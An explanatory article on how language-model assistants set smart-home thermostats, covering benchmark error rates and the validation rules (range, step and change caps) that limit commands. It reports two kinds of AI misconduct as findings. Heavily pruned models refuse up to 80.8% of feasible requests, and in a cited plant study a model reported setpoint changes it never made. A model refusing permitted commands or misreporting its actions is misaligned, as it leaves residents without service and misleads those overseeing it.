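# Limits on what a language model can do with thermostats and other home devices

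## How a language model controls a thermostat

In a smart home, software can read and change the settings of lights, locks, heating and other devices. Since about 2023, developers have been connecting this software to large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text piece by piece. A resident asks for something in everyday words, and the model turns the request into commands. Many of these commands contain a number, such as a brightness or a target temperature, and occasionally that number is not what anyone in the house wanted. Engineers therefore use ordinary, predictable code to limit what a command can do, whatever text the model produces.

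Such assistants are now consumer products, including Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+. Gemini for Home was expanding to six more countries in late 2026, according to TechRadar's *Another batch of Google Home updates are arriving*. Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* describes a toolkit, still in preview, that lets appliance makers give Alexa+ access to all of an appliance's functions, such as a washing machine's 30 cycles. Home Assistant, an open-source smart home platform, let models from Google and OpenAI control devices in June 2024, as its post *AI agents for the smart home* announced. Home Assistant's public documentation clearly explains how a user's request becomes a command to a boiler.

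### From speech to heat

A resident in a hallway might say "it's a bit chilly in here" without naming a device or giving a number. The thermostat on the wall has a setpoint, the target value a device works towards, of 20 °C, while the air might be at 18.5 °C.

In *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt (2026) built an assistant that runs entirely on hardware in the home, with one graphics card doing the heavy computation. The assistant first transcribes the user's speech. A small desk unit detects a wake word and streams the audio to the computer, treating one second of silence as the end of the sentence. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, then converts the audio to text.

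A program now assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Get ready for a party* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt with four parts: a statement that the model controls a smart home, the state of the devices and the user's location, the user's command, and an instruction to answer in JSON, a plain-text format of named values that programs can read. The device list can be very long. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studied an open-source system with the device lists of a real household and a real office, and found that the prompt for device control averaged 28,122 tokens (words or fragments of words). Perhaps a line or two of this matters for the chilly hallway: a thermostat, its setpoint and the measured temperature.

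The model's only output is text. To act on the house it writes a tool call, a structured command, with a tool name and arguments, that a program carries out:

```json
{
  "tool": "set_temperature",
  "arguments": {
    "device": "hallway_thermostat",
    "temperature": 21
  }
}
```

Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments' names, types and permitted values. Here, "device" would be text and "temperature" a number. Formats differ between systems. Hewitt's model, for example, returns part of the home's description with the new values filled in, which has much the same effect.

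The model's text does not change the heating until a program acts on it. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant in which the program parses the text into a tool and an argument, and raises an error if the text does not fit the format. Home Assistant's developer documentation describes a similar routine, in which the platform converts the arguments, validates them against the schema and runs the tool's code. The platform then returns the result, or a description of the failure, to the model, which can write another call. The documentation's sample code allows up to ten such rounds per request.

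A validation layer, which is code outside the model, can also check each tool call against fixed rules before it reaches the device. Hewitt's version, the "gatekeeper", compares every proposed change with a file that describes the home. It rejects devices and attributes that do not exist, and the sample entry for heating permits 14 to 35 °C in steps of 0.5 °C. Other recent designs divide the work in the same way. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) leaves interpretation and planning to the model and uses a separate executor to restrict the actions. *LocalIntent* (2026), a design for building automation, lets only validated commands reach the dispatcher, though its experiments did not operate any physical device.

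The platform turns an approved call into an instruction to the thermostat. Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* documents the action, `climate.set_temperature`, whose "temperature" field holds the setpoint. Setting that field to 21 raises the hallway thermostat's setpoint from 20 to 21 °C.

Once the thermostat has a setpoint, its own controller compares the measured temperature with that setpoint and switches the heating on or off, without needing the language model. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, a manual for open-source device software, describes the equivalent loop for cooling. The controller starts cooling when the reading rises above the upper target and goes idle when the reading is back in the desired range. It can't tell whether a setpoint is a mistake, so it keeps following a bad one until somebody or something replaces it.

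The model also writes a reply, which is read aloud to the resident and is only moderately good evidence of what the heating did. Hewitt rated 390 replies and found 12 that did not match the accompanying device change.

### Why the number varies and the check does not

The request "it's a bit chilly in here" may produce a setting of 21 °C today and 22 °C tomorrow, partly because of sampling. For each next piece of text, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.6 for 21, 0.3 for 22 and 0.1 for 23, ten identical requests would produce, on average, six calls for 21 °C, three for 22 °C and one for 23 °C.

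The sampling temperature, a setting unrelated to heat, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidate. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which changes the figures above to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the program always takes the most likely candidate.

Hewitt tried four sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 on one model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Averaged over three home layouts, the share of commands it handled correctly stayed between 88.7% and 89.8%. In the most complex layout, the share fell from 84.4% at a sampling temperature of 0.4 to 81.5% at 1.0. These scores measure correctness, so they don't show how often a repeated request produced a different number.

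Even at a sampling temperature of zero, a language model's response can vary between requests because the prompt seldom repeats. King and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the command "I am tired", and in nearly every trial it turned on all the lights in the home. When they added "and I need to work", it turned on the living room lights and left everything else off. When they added "and I want to sleep" instead, the only light it turned on was the bedside lamp. Responses to "get ready for a party" also improved when the home in the prompt included a television and a speaker. Current models handle vague requests far better than GPT-3 did, but their output still depends on the wording of the request and the rest of the prompt.

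Some variation in the setpoints a language model chooses for a thermostat is welcome. The model should choose a different setpoint when the hallway is at 17 °C on a winter morning than when it is at 19.5 °C at noon. Any limit on the model has to allow for such differences.

A range check is a much simpler kind of program. It checks whether 23 lies between 16 and 24 and returns the same answer every time. To limit the size of a change, the code must also read the current setpoint, so a request for 23 °C can pass when the thermostat is set to 21 °C and fail when it is set to 20 °C. The same inputs still give the same result, so an engineer can test such a rule at its limits and then rely on it. Hewitt cautions that the gatekeeper is only as reliable as the file that lists the devices and their permitted values.

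The range check uses only the requested temperature, so it can't detect a setting that contradicts what the resident meant. If the hallway was warmer than 19 °C and the model responded to "it's a bit chilly in here" by setting the thermostat to 19 °C, the call would pass any reasonable range check, but the hallway would get colder.

### Assistants that matched phrases

Earlier voice assistants avoided much of this trouble by only matching sentences to templates, such as "set the heating to" followed by a number. Each template led to one fixed action with slots for the details. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists actions like these, including one that sets a light's brightness from 0 to 100 and another that sets a media player's volume on the same scale. The program copies the number from the sentence into the slot.

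"It's a bit chilly in here" fits no such template. King and colleagues report that Google Home responds to requests like this with "I'm sorry, I didn't understand", and Hewitt notes that other systems often stay silent. Even small departures from a template could make a command fail. In *Assist intents containing decimal point not working*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, a user with a home-made template reports that "set heat to 18" worked but "set heat to 18.5" did not. People also had to remember device names exactly, according to Android Central's *Google finally fixed Gemini for Home so you can stop yelling*. Gemini did not immediately fix the problem with names, and for months it confused a living room lamp with a living room light, according to the same article.

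Phrase matching rarely invented a setpoint because it took the number from the speaker's words, and it had no way to produce one if the request contained no number. The setpoint could still be wrong if the speaker misspoke or the speech recogniser transcribed "eighteen" as "eighty". A language model has to choose a setpoint itself when someone says "a bit chilly", and it can make an arithmetic error, mix up units or misread the request.

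Some homes now use both methods. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a phrase matcher that handles a fixed list of commands, mostly for home control, and a language model for more open-ended requests. King and colleagues had proposed a similar combination because GPT-3 took two to three seconds to process a command as simple as turning on a light. Home Assistant built the model's standard tools on the phrase matcher's actions, so the model can access only the devices that the phrase matcher can, and it cannot perform administrative tasks.

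### The hallway thermostat and its limits

The hallway thermostat makes a convenient worked example. Its setpoint is 20 °C, and its owner has put three rules into the validation layer:

- a range limit, meaning a fixed lowest and highest value that a setting may take, of 16 to 24 °C;
- a change cap, the most that one command may move a setting from its present value, of 2 °C;
- a cumulative cap, the most that all commands together may move a setting within a period, of 3 °C per hour.

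If nobody has touched the thermostat in the past hour, the call for 21 °C satisfies all three of the owner's rules. A call for 27 °C does not, and the code can handle it in several ways. It can reject the command and leave the thermostat at 20 °C, or clip the value to the nearest permitted one, here 22 °C. It can also fall back on a preset rule or value, such as the setpoint from the household's normal schedule, or ask for confirmation and wait until a person approves the command. The owner's rules are fairly tight compared with Hewitt's sample entry for heating, whose ceiling of 35 °C would have allowed the 27 °C call.

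A limit can sit at any of six places along the path from request to heat:

- In the prompt, a limit is a line of text for the model to follow, as in the example that *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) prints, where a bedroom light has a brightness of 65 and a stated range of 0 to 100.
- In the schema, a limit is a minimum and maximum attached to the "temperature" argument, which a program can check afterwards or enforce during writing through constrained decoding, a method of generating text so that only words allowed by the schema can appear.
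- In the validation layer, a limit is a rule in separate code, and *Device Context Protocol* (2026) describes one such layer that refuses a bad call before any data reaches the device.
- In the platform, a limit covers requests from any source, and Home Assistant has checked requested temperatures against each thermostat's declared minimum and maximum since version 2024.8, as Home Assistant's *Climate entity now validates temperature provided in action calls* (2024) explains.
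- In the device, a limit is part of the controller's own software, such as the minimum off time of 300 seconds for cooling in ESPHome's sample configuration.
- With the user, a limit is a question that someone must answer before the command runs, and the assistant that Rivkin and colleagues built already has a tool that asks a question aloud and waits for the reply.

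## How models come to choose wrong settings

A range limit of 16 to 24 °C stops a language model from setting the hallway thermostat to 68, but it allows a setting of 23 °C that nobody wanted. How well the limit protects a home depends on which mistakes models make in practice. Researchers have tested for these mistakes with thousands of household commands, mostly in simulated homes.

### How often the setting is wrong

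Hewitt's tests are especially useful because they score the choice of device separately from the choice of setting. Hewitt wrote down the correct result for each of 390 commands, such as "i would prefer to make the glow 30 percent", and gave the commands to 14 versions of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models controlled simulated homes with 6, 12 or 24 devices.

In the largest home, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters chose the right device for 85.4% of commands, and got both the device and the setting right for 77.4%. A version tuned to follow instructions reached 93.3% and 84.4% with a longer prompt that told it to work out the intention and check its answer. It still chose a suitable device but a wrong setting for about 9% of commands.

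Hewitt also sorted the errors by type. These are the results for four models in the 24-device home with the short prompt, as percentages of all commands:

| Result | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Phi-4 14B | Hermes 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.4 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 65.6 |
| Changed nothing, though a suitable device existed | 12.6 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong value | 5.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 16.9 |
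| Wrong attribute of a suitable device | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Attribute that does not exist | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Wrong device | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Changed a device when none was suitable | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Device that does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The most common failure for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 was changing nothing, often because they asked a question when several devices could fit the request. That can annoy a resident, but it leaves the thermostat at 20 °C. Phi-4 nearly always acted, and it sent more wrong values. In the larger homes, the longer prompt similarly led the models Hewitt tried it with to overlook fewer devices but get more values wrong.

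The three models that Hewitt compared by subject did better on temperature commands than on most other kinds, getting 90% to 97% right, compared with 52% to 58% for music, films and television channels. There were only about 30 temperature commands, though, so one mistake changes a score by more than three points. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a better guide to what a household can run on its own hardware than to the best models of late 2026.

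Hewitt ran each command only once per model, prompt and home, so the results don't measure how much a model's answers to "a bit warmer" would vary between runs.

### Requests with no number

When a resident says "it's a bit chilly in here", the model has to work out that they want heat and then decide how much. Tests often check only the first step. Hewitt gave Qwen2.5 40 commands about moods and preferences, and judged that 67.5% of the responses contained only relevant actions, while 30% were irrelevant or refusals. An action counted as relevant if it could suit the request, so a sensible 21 °C and an unwelcome 24 °C might both pass.

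Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, compared vague requests with explicit ones. In their simulator, the temperature, humidity, light and air quality of a room change as its devices run, so a program can check what the model's actions achieved. One vague request was "It feels too stuffy here in the living room", which called for a change in humidity. The explicit requests named a device and a value, such as an air purifier's fan at 100%. Each kind had 50 feasible tasks, and these are the success rates for five of the 11 models:

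| Model | Vague request | Explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62% | 52% |

Nine of the 11 models did worse on the vague requests, some by only a few points. A model that left the home in the right state still failed if it had skipped a required look-up, such as listing the devices in the room. GPT-4.1, which scored 44%, may therefore have chosen the right setting in some of the cases it failed.

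Newer models do much better with vague requests if they can gather information first. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model read a full description of the home and gave a single answer. In the second, it started with a list of rooms and devices, and used tools to look up their settings and operate them. On ambiguous requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 61.3% of the time in the first condition and 91.3% in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 72.7% to 92.0%. With tools, both models scored within two or three points of their results on clear commands for a single device.

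A suitable question could also count as a success on these tasks, so the 92% doesn't measure how many vague requests ended in a good setting. In the single-answer condition, *SMH-Bench* counted 46 errors in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted when it should have asked for clarification, and 32 such errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model can also leave the number out. One user in the same benchmark asked for an electric water heater to start heating. The command needed a mode, a quantity of water and a target temperature. The model had looked up these requirements but sent only the mode, "quick", so the simulator rejected the call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 56 errors of this general kind when it used tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 33 and GPT-5.4 made 9. An omitted temperature does little harm when the code rejects the call, but it would matter more on a device that filled in a default value.

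### Changes mistaken for targets

Someone in Hewitt's recordings asked for a television on channel 17 to go "back two". Qwen2.5 set the channel to -2. After the correction "you need to do the calculation", it set the channel to 15.

Most device commands take a target, so a relative request requires a small sum:

new setting = current setting + requested change

If the hallway thermostat is set to 20 °C, "down two" should change it to 18 °C. A model that sends only the change will send −2 °C or 2 °C, and any reasonable range limit would reject both. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same mistake can produce a permitted value. If a light is at 60% and the resident says "up ten", a model that sends 10 dims the light to 10% instead of raising it to 70%.

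The sum also goes wrong if the current setting is out of date. Hewitt's assistant keeps its own record of the home and copies it into each prompt, and Hewitt warns that the record becomes false if it includes a change that a device could not carry out. Similarly, if a resident turned the hallway thermostat down to 18 °C by hand and the prompt still listed 20 °C, a request for "a degree warmer" would produce 21 °C rather than 19 °C, a rise of three degrees instead of one.

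Looking up the current setting just before acting would avoid this, but Seo and colleagues found that models often acted without checking the state of the devices or the room. Even a correct record doesn't guarantee a correct response. When one user asked for more noise, Qwen2.5 returned the television's existing settings, with an explanation that it was keeping the television running as it was.

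### Units, extreme requests and misheard words

Another speaker told Hewitt's assistant to set the air conditioning to 95. Qwen2.5 passed on the 95, and the gatekeeper blocked it because the permitted range was 14 to 35 °C. It is unclear whether the speaker was thinking in Fahrenheit. The same collection of recordings includes a request for "77 fahrenheit", and 95 °F happens to be exactly 35 °C, the top of the permitted range:

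(95 − 32) × 5/9 = 35

Confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius usually produces an obvious error in a target temperature, because comfortable rooms are roughly 60 to 75 in Fahrenheit and 16 to 24 in Celsius. The error is harder to spot in a relative request. Two Fahrenheit degrees are only about 1.1 Celsius degrees, so if an American guest asks for two degrees warmer and the model raises a Celsius thermostat by two, it overshoots by about 0.9 °C but the setting stays well within the comfortable range.

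If the speaker meant 95 °C, the model obeyed an absurd request literally. Safety training may not prevent this, because the words sound harmless. Hewitt also gave three models, including Qwen2.5, the openly harmful requests "flood my house" and "set my house on fire", and all three refused. Strange requests can also lead to many ordinary changes at once. When asked to "simulate the feeling of being in a library on the moon", Qwen2.5 returned settings for all 24 devices in the home, including 25 °C for the air conditioning, which is well within the unit's limits.

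Speech recognition adds errors before the language model receives any text. In one recording, a person said "I'm dehydrating" near a television, and Whisper's transcript began with "crooks could flood england with 5 pound notes", so the language model would have received a number the user never said. All the recognisers Hewitt tested commonly transcribed "unmute" as "mute", which reverses the request. They also confused similar-sounding words such as "decrease" and "degrees".

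The language model can often recover the meaning from an imperfect transcript. When Hewitt played the recordings to the complete assistant, Whisper got about 11% of the words wrong, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose the right device and setting for 78.5% of commands, compared with 84.4% when it was given accurate text. Mishearing may not explain the whole drop, because the complete assistant also used a compressed version of the model to save memory.

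### Wrong devices and impossible requests

A model can apply a correct number to the wrong setting, or act on the wrong device. When asked to "make the bedrooms purifier 30", Qwen2.5 set the air purifier's humidity to 30, although the purifier had no humidity setting. When asked to "enable arming in the flat", a request about security, the model set an alarm clock for nine o'clock on Saturday.

HomeBench, a benchmark released in 2025, contains about 175,000 tests of this sort. Some of its instructions are valid, some ask for things the home can't do, and some mix the two. The mixed instructions for several devices were the hardest, and the best model in the original study completed only 38% of them.

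That figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 of the mixed instructions, chosen at random. A Grok 4 model scored 89.9% with an optimised prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.6% and GPT-5 mini scored 86.2%. Gemma 2, an older model with 27 billion parameters, scored 37.7%.

These scores are not directly comparable with the original 38%, because they use F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of the necessary commands that it sent. If a request needs three commands and the model sends two correctly and gets the third wrong, both shares are two thirds, so the F1 score is 67% even though the request as a whole has failed. A model can average nearly 90% on this measure and still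 set one device wrongly in a fair number of requests.

Letting the models act step by step and observe the results made little difference on HomeBench. Most scored slightly lower, whereas tools had helped a great deal with the ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench*. This is probably because the HomeBench prompts already listed the relevant devices and commands, so the models had little left to look up.

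*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* sorts errors by which part of the command is wrong: the operation, the device, the name of the argument or the value. In "set the bedroom light's brightness to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is "brightness" and the value is 50. Even full-size models got the device wrong more often than any other part.

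The gap widened when the researchers pruned the models, removing parts of them to reduce the computing resources they need. With half of a model removed, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the argument name. Operations and argument names come from a short list that repeats across homes, while the right device and value depend on the home and the request. If a household runs a small model locally, the number in a command may become unreliable while the rest of the command still looks correct.

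Heavy pruning also made models refuse too much. An unpruned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters refused 7.7% of the HomeBench requests it could have carried out. With half of it removed by one pruning method, it refused 80.8%. The pruned model also correctly took no action on 99.9% of the impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of those.

Large homes make the choice of device harder for full-size models too. In *SMH-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools completed 85.6% of tasks in small homes, which averaged between five and six devices. In a home with 135 devices, it completed 57.7%.

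### Models that set the heater's power

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) gave models the job that a thermostat's controller normally does. The models had to keep the air in a 50 × 50 × 60 cm box at a target temperature that changed over about six hours. Every minute, the model received the target and the temperatures inside and outside the box. It then turned the fans on or off and set the heater's duty cycle, the fraction of full power to use, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

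The researchers describe the box with a short equation:

dT/dt = H/(ρVc) − F(T − T_out)/V

The left side is the rate at which the temperature T changes. H is the heater's power, F is the flow of air from the fans, V is the volume of the box, and ρ and c are the density and specific heat of air. The first term on the right is never negative, so the heater can only warm the box. The fans cool the box if T is above the outside temperature, T_out, and warm it if T is below. A model that gets the fans' effect wrong can therefore push the temperature in the wrong direction.

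A model can also be right to raise or lower the heating but change it by the wrong amount. The box holds only 0.15 cubic metres of air, and by this equation every 10 watts of heating would warm it by about 3 °C a minute. The air in the real box was hotter near the heater, and the researchers had to adjust the equation to match their measurements. Still, if the model sets the duty cycle too high, the heater runs at that setting for a full minute before the model can correct it.

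Østensen and colleagues found that the three smallest models, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral 7B, often got the effects of the heater and fans wrong or gave inconsistent reasons for their choices. Qwen3 14B and GPT-4o followed the target accurately, and they controlled the devices more smoothly and used less energy when they could test a plan on the equation before acting.

A range limit would do little to prevent the smaller models' mistakes. Any duty cycle from 0 to 1 is allowed, including full power when the box is already too hot. A model that only chooses a setpoint has fewer ways to go wrong, because an ordinary thermostat will at least turn the heating off once the room reaches that setpoint.

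### Which errors a range limit can catch

The same kinds of error could occur on the hallway thermostat, with its setpoint of 20 °C and its range of 16 to 24 °C. The examples below are invented:

| Request and mistake | Setting sent | Does the range limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Down two", with the change sent as a target | −2 °C | Yes |
| "Make it 68", meant in Fahrenheit | 68 °C | Yes |
| "As hot as it goes", taken literally | 35 °C | Yes |
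| "Eighteen", heard as "eighty" | 80 °C | Yes |
| "Eighteen", heard as "nineteen" | 19 °C | No |
| "A bit chilly", answered with far too much heat | 24 °C | No |
| "A bit chilly", answered in the wrong direction | 19 °C | No |
| "A degree warmer", when the real setpoint is 18 °C | 21 °C | No |
| "Warm up the hallway", sent to the bedroom thermostat | 21 °C | No |

The limit stops the most dramatic errors, but these seem to be a small minority. In the trial of Hewitt's complete assistant, the 14-billion-parameter model sent an out-of-range number in only 5 of 390 commands. In about 84, it chose a wrong device or setting, or wrongly did nothing. Many commands concerned locks, switches and other devices without a numerical setting, so the share of out-of-range errors could be higher for thermostats alone.

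Models can also make serious mistakes with permitted values on devices other than thermostats. In one response that Qwen2.5 described as guarding the home, it locked the front door but set the garage door lock to "unlocked".

For assistants already on sale, the evidence is mostly complaints and reviews, which don't provide an error rate. The mix-ups between lamps and lights in Gemini for Home illustrate the wrong-device problem. Hewitt also cites a 2025 article that found Gemini unreliable with basic commands and less trustworthy than the Google Assistant it was replacing.

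## Limits on range, step size and change

The code can compare a request with the thermostat's current setpoint to catch an unwanted setting within the permitted range, such as 24 °C for a slightly chilly hallway. Other rules use the setpoints from the past hour, the time of the last command, or a second setpoint for cooling. Each rule is a short inequality that ordinary code can check exactly.

### Range and step

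If x is the requested setpoint, L the lowest permitted value and U the highest, the range limit is:

L ≤ x ≤ U

The hallway thermostat's permitted range is 16 ≤ x ≤ 24. Both ends are included, so 24 passes and 24.5 fails. Home Assistant's *Clamp (constrain) a value* is the manual page for a function that brings an out-of-range number back within its limits. That function also includes both ends, and the page's thermostat example uses 16 and 28.

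Many thermostats already have their own range limits. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023) sets out a common standard for smart home devices, under which thermostats can have two layers of limits. The manufacturer's limits are 7 to 30 °C for heating and 16 to 32 °C for cooling by default. The owner can set narrower limits within these, for example to save power in a commercial building. A setpoint has to satisfy every range that applies, so the permitted range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. For a Matter thermostat with the default heating limits and the hallway owner's rule, the permitted range is 16 to 24 °C.

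A step grid permits only evenly spaced values:

x = L + k·g, where k is a whole number and g is the step

With a step of 0.5 °C, the hallway thermostat has 17 permitted settings, and a call for 21.3 °C fails. The step limit mostly keeps commands to values the device can use. It does little to prevent harm, because an unwanted setting such as 24 °C can still be permitted. It can also block reasonable requests. For example, 70 °F is an ordinary room temperature, but it converts to 21.1 °C, which a strict half-degree step rejects.

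Code that checks whether a temperature is on the grid can also reject valid values, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. On a grid of tenths counted from 16 °C, for example, (16.3 − 16)/0.1 comes out very slightly above 3, so a check that requires an exact whole number would reject 16.3 °C. Storing temperatures as whole tenths of a degree, so that 16.3 becomes 163, avoids the problem.

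### How far one command may move the setpoint

A change cap of d compares the request with the present setpoint, s:

|x − s| ≤ d

The bars mean the size of the difference regardless of its sign, so the rule limits falls as well as rises. At a setpoint of 20 °C, a cap of 2 °C permits anything from 18 to 22 °C. The call must satisfy the range limit too, so the permitted set is again an overlap:

max(L, s − d) ≤ x ≤ min(U, s + d)

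A call for 68 is outside the range. A call for 23 is within the range but exceeds the change cap, because it is 3 °C away from 20. A call for 22 is within both limits.

The permitted set moves with the setpoint:

| Present setpoint | Range limit permits | Change cap permits | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 16 to 24 °C | 15 to 19 °C | 16 to 19 °C |
| 20 °C | 16 to 24 °C | 18 to 22 °C | 18 to 22 °C |
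| 23 °C | 16 to 24 °C | 21 to 25 °C | 21 to 24 °C |
| 12 °C | 16 to 24 °C | 10 to 14 °C | nothing |

The setpoint could be at 12 °C if the owner turned the thermostat down by hand before a holiday. No new setpoint would then satisfy both the range and the change cap. Home Assistant's function returns the minimum whenever the minimum exceeds the maximum, so if a programmer passed it the limits 16 and 14, every request would produce 16 °C, a rise of twice the change cap. The code should therefore first check that the two limits overlap. One reasonable exception to the range rule is to let commands move an out-of-range setpoint towards the range in steps no larger than the cap, here to 14 °C and then to 16 °C.

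The change cap catches some mistakes that pass the range check. It blocks the 24 °C setting that a model might send in response to "a bit chilly". If a light is at 60% and a model misreads "up ten" as a target of 10%, a cap of 30 percentage points would block the change. The cap doesn't catch small changes in the wrong direction.

### Repeated small commands

A cap on each command puts no cap on their sum. If every command moves the setpoint by the full d in the same direction, then after n commands it has moved by:

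n·d

With a cap of 2 °C per command, two commands can still take the hallway from 20 to 24 °C, the top of its range. On a device with a wider range, five could take it to 30 °C. A single request from a resident can be enough, because the Home Assistant sample code described earlier lets a model make up to ten rounds of tool calls per request. If a call to set 24 °C failed, the model could set 22 °C and then 24 °C. A change cap alone therefore only slows the drift, and barely slows it if the commands arrive seconds apart.

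One remedy is a waiting time, w, between accepted commands:

time now − time of last command ≥ w

A waiting time of 15 minutes with a change cap of 2 °C still permits four commands an hour, which can move the setpoint by 8 °C. Some controllers have a waiting time built in because they act on a schedule. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a system in which a language model sets heating and cooling for five zones of a simulated building, plans 75 minutes ahead but applies a new pair of setpoints only every 15 minutes. In a home, a waiting time means that a resident who gets 22 °C by mistake has to wait to correct it by voice, unless the code exempts reversals.

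The other remedy is a cumulative cap, D, on what all the commands in a period do together. If r is the setpoint at the start of the period, the rule can be written as:

|x − r| ≤ D

The hallway's cumulative cap is 3 °C per hour. The table follows a series of calls, starting from 20 °C and assuming that a failed call leaves the thermostat as it was:

| Time | Call | Range, 16 to 24 °C | Change cap, 2 °C | Cumulative cap, 3 °C per hour | Setpoint afterwards |
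|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 68 °C | fails | fails | fails | 20 °C |
| 10:01 | 23 °C | passes | fails | passes | 20 °C |
| 10:02 | 22 °C | passes | passes | passes | 22 °C |
| 10:05 | 24 °C | passes | passes | fails | 22 °C |
| 10:06 | 23 °C | passes | passes | passes | 23 °C |

At 10:05, the call for 24 °C is 2 °C above the present setpoint but 4 °C above the setpoint at the start of the hour. The range limit allows 16 to 24 °C, the step limit allows 20 to 24 °C, and the limit on change over the hour allows 17 to 23 °C, so the setpoint can only be between 20 and 23 °C.

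An hourly limit on change must also specify how the hour is measured. If a 3 °C limit resets on the hour, commands at 10:58, 10:59 and 11:00 can raise the hallway setpoint from 20 to 22, 23 and then 24 °C within two minutes. A rolling hour prevents this. The strictest version refuses any request that differs by more than 3 °C from even one setpoint the thermostat has had in the past 60 minutes.

Even then, the setpoint can move 3 °C in one hour and another 3 °C in the next. Only the range limit sets a final bound, so the other rules can supplement it but not replace it. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a guard on a Korean test plant that combines absolute limits, a step size, hourly and cumulative change limits, and a waiting time.

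### Net displacement and total movement

Suppose the setpoint goes from 20 to 22, back to 20 and up to 22 again. It has ended 2 °C from where it started, but it has travelled 6 °C. A cumulative cap can count either figure. The rule |x − r| ≤ D counts net displacement. A cap on total movement adds up the size of every change:

|s₁ − s₀| + |s₂ − s₁| + … + |x − s| ≤ D

Here s₀ is the setpoint at the start of the period, s₁ and s₂ are the setpoints after the first two commands, and s is still the present setpoint. Total movement is always at least as large as net displacement, so a 3 °C cap on total movement also limits net displacement to 3 °C. A cap on net displacement alone does not limit total movement, because a model could still switch between 20 and 22 °C all afternoon.

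The stricter cap on total movement can stop a resident from undoing a change. If a model raises the hallway from 20 to 22 °C and the resident says "no, put it back", the reversal would bring the total to 4 °C, so a 3 °C cap blocks it. A cap on net change allows the reversal. The net cap is better for comfort, and the hallway rule uses it. Total movement matters more for equipment that wears faster or runs less efficiently when it starts often. An owner who cares about both could cap the net at 3 °C and the total at, say, 8 °C per hour.

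### Why the code must read the thermostat

Any rule that contains s is reliable only if the code has the correct value for s. In the earlier example of an out-of-date record, the model sent 21 °C to a thermostat that was recorded as being at 20 °C but was actually at 18 °C. The command passes the check because the code calculates a change of 1 °C, even though the actual change of 3 °C is over the limit.

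If the check allows changes of up to d and the recorded setpoint is wrong by e, a call that passes can move the actual setpoint by as much as d + e. An outdated record can also block harmless requests. If the hallway thermostat is set to 23 °C but the record still lists 20 °C, the check would count a call for 24 °C as a 4 °C change instead of 1 °C.

A model's account of its actions can be wrong, so the actual values still need to be read. Joo and Kim found that in at least four of 14 live runs, the model reported setpoint changes it had never made. Their safety code reads each value back from the plant after writing it.

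The code should also handle commands one at a time and read the setpoint again before each one. If a model sends calls for 22 and 18 °C together and the program checks both against the starting value of 20 °C, both pass, but the later one moves the setpoint by 4 °C. Someone could still turn the dial between the reading and the write, but that interval is far shorter than the minutes or hours for which a stored record can be wrong.

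A relative command avoids the stale reading because the device does the addition. For example, the Connectivity Standards Alliance's standard has a step command that adds an amount to a coloured light's current colour values. But if the connection is unreliable and a program resends "up one degree" because it received no acknowledgement, the setpoint may rise by two degrees. Resending "set to 21" doesn't cause this problem.

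### When a person has just changed the setting

A fresh reading shows the current setpoint, but not whether the code should leave it alone. If a resident turns the hallway down to 18 °C at 10:00 and the model sends 20 °C at 10:01, following an earlier instruction to keep the house warm, the change is exactly 2 °C, so it passes the change cap even though it undoes what the resident did a minute before.

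A separate rule can block automatic commands for a while after a person changes the setting. Joo and Kim's code includes such a check. On a home thermostat, the code needs a way to find out who made the last change. Matter thermostats can record whether the change was manual, scheduled or external, though these records are optional. Matter.js, an open-source implementation that reproduces the wording of the newer version 1.5.1 of the standard, also lists the size and time of the change. "Manual" means a change made at the thermostat itself. A tap in a phone app and a language model's tool call could both appear as "external", so the assistant needs its own log to tell them apart.

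The block should not apply to every command the model sends. If someone turns the dial to 18 °C and then says "actually, make it 19", they have clearly asked for the second change, and making them wait would be a nuisance.

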